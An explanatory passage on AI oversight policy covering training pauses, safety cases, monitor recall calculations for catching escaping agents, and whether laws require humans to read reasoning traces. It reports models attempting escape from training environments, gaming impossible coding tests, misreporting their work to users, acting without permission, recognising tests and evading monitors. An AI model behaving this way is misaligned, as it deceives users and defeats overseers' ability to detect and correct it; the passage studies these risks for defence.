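Restarting training is harder to automate. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence about the models and safeguards from smaller runs. Models can produce much of this evidence. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments. But somebody still has to decide how many failed escape attempts are enough to restart training, and no test so far shows that a model can make that decision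 well.

Reporting how often models misbehave requires reference labels, but people don't always have to supply them. A developer can automatically count how often agents "pass" a coding test that is impossible to pass honestly. To report a rate of deception or scheming, however, people have to define the behaviour and label at least a random sample. Otherwise, the published rate may mostly reflect the grader's biases. In March, OpenAI could report how many cases its monitor flagged but not a reliable rate, because it couldn't yet confidently measure how many the monitor missed.

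Declaring a system safe is the most demanding task, and the one for which automated monitoring is least adequate. Korbak and colleagues point out that knowing a monitor's accuracy isn't enough, because most of the risk may come from a person or model that is trying to evade the monitor. They recommend having a red team attack it. They also say it is unclear how monitorable a model has to be before a developer can rely on monitoring for safety.

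It is easier to show that a model isn't ready than to show that it is. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A few clear failures were enough to justify holding it back. If it had passed, OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the tests covered the right failures and whether the model had recognised them as tests.

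### What would a safety case require of monitoring?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case must include the reasons the results support the conclusion.

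OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes applying the idea to training by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

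The Indian Express reports that the guidelines recommend a live monitoring system with high recall, a priority alert that reaches someone on call, and an automatic pause before an affected run can do harm. Under the guidelines, the graders used in training shouldn't see the model's reasoning, and developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. People have to answer the alerts and manually review training data alongside cleaning by agents, but the guidelines don't require anyone to read a sample of reasoning traces.

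"High recall" is also too vague to support a safety case by itself. Suppose a developer wants to argue that it would stop an escaping agent in time. Its monitor covers 95% of the relevant work and flags 90% of the escapes it reads, and 90% of those flags receive a timely response. If these chances are independent, the developer stops 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of escapes. Adding a second monitor with an error correlation of 0.5 raises recall to 94.5% and the total to about 81%. Raising timely responses to 99% instead brings the total to about 85%. In this example, better on-call cover or a reliable automatic pause would stop more escapes than another monitor.

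The developer would need separate evidence for each of the three numbers. It can measure coverage and response times from logs, but it needs planted cases, recorded incidents or human labels to measure recall. OpenAI plans to make adversarial auditing by AI agents a core source of evidence for its safety cases. These agents can try far more situations than people could, but if models look for the failures, judge them and write up the results, the safety case will have the same problem as a monitor tested only against other models. Having people check a sample at each step would reduce that risk with fairly little effort.

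The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't apply to using a finished model inside or outside the company. thezvi isn't sure it would be enough, but writes that full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today". By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This makes some people responsible for the conclusion, although "may" doesn't specify how often they are involved.

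Outside checks are still limited. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the public summary of their review. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could require companies to let outsiders label a sample of their traces, but nobody has announced such a rule.

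### Does the law require a human reader?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most obvious candidate for a law that requires human review, but it doesn't require a person to read reasoning traces. It applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Once it takes effect, providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system.

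The article comes closest to requiring a human check of every case in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they check the match rather than a model's reasoning.

An employer that uses a reasoning model to rank job applicants would need someone who can question and override the rankings. Reading the model's reasoning traces might help that person, but she could also rely on them too heavily, since an applicant's age can affect a score without appearing in the trace. Comparing the scores of applications that differ only in the applicant's age would be a better check.

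Most of the monitoring in this debate happens in training runs and internal coding work, but the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary coding agents. Other rules cover the developers of the most capable models, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework to show how its practices fit both.

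These rules are mainly about assessing severe risks, documenting safeguards and reporting serious incidents. California's law also requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly covers internal use in some cases, although it mainly concerns models the company releases. Neither set of rules appears to require that a person, rather than another model, read the traces or review the flags.
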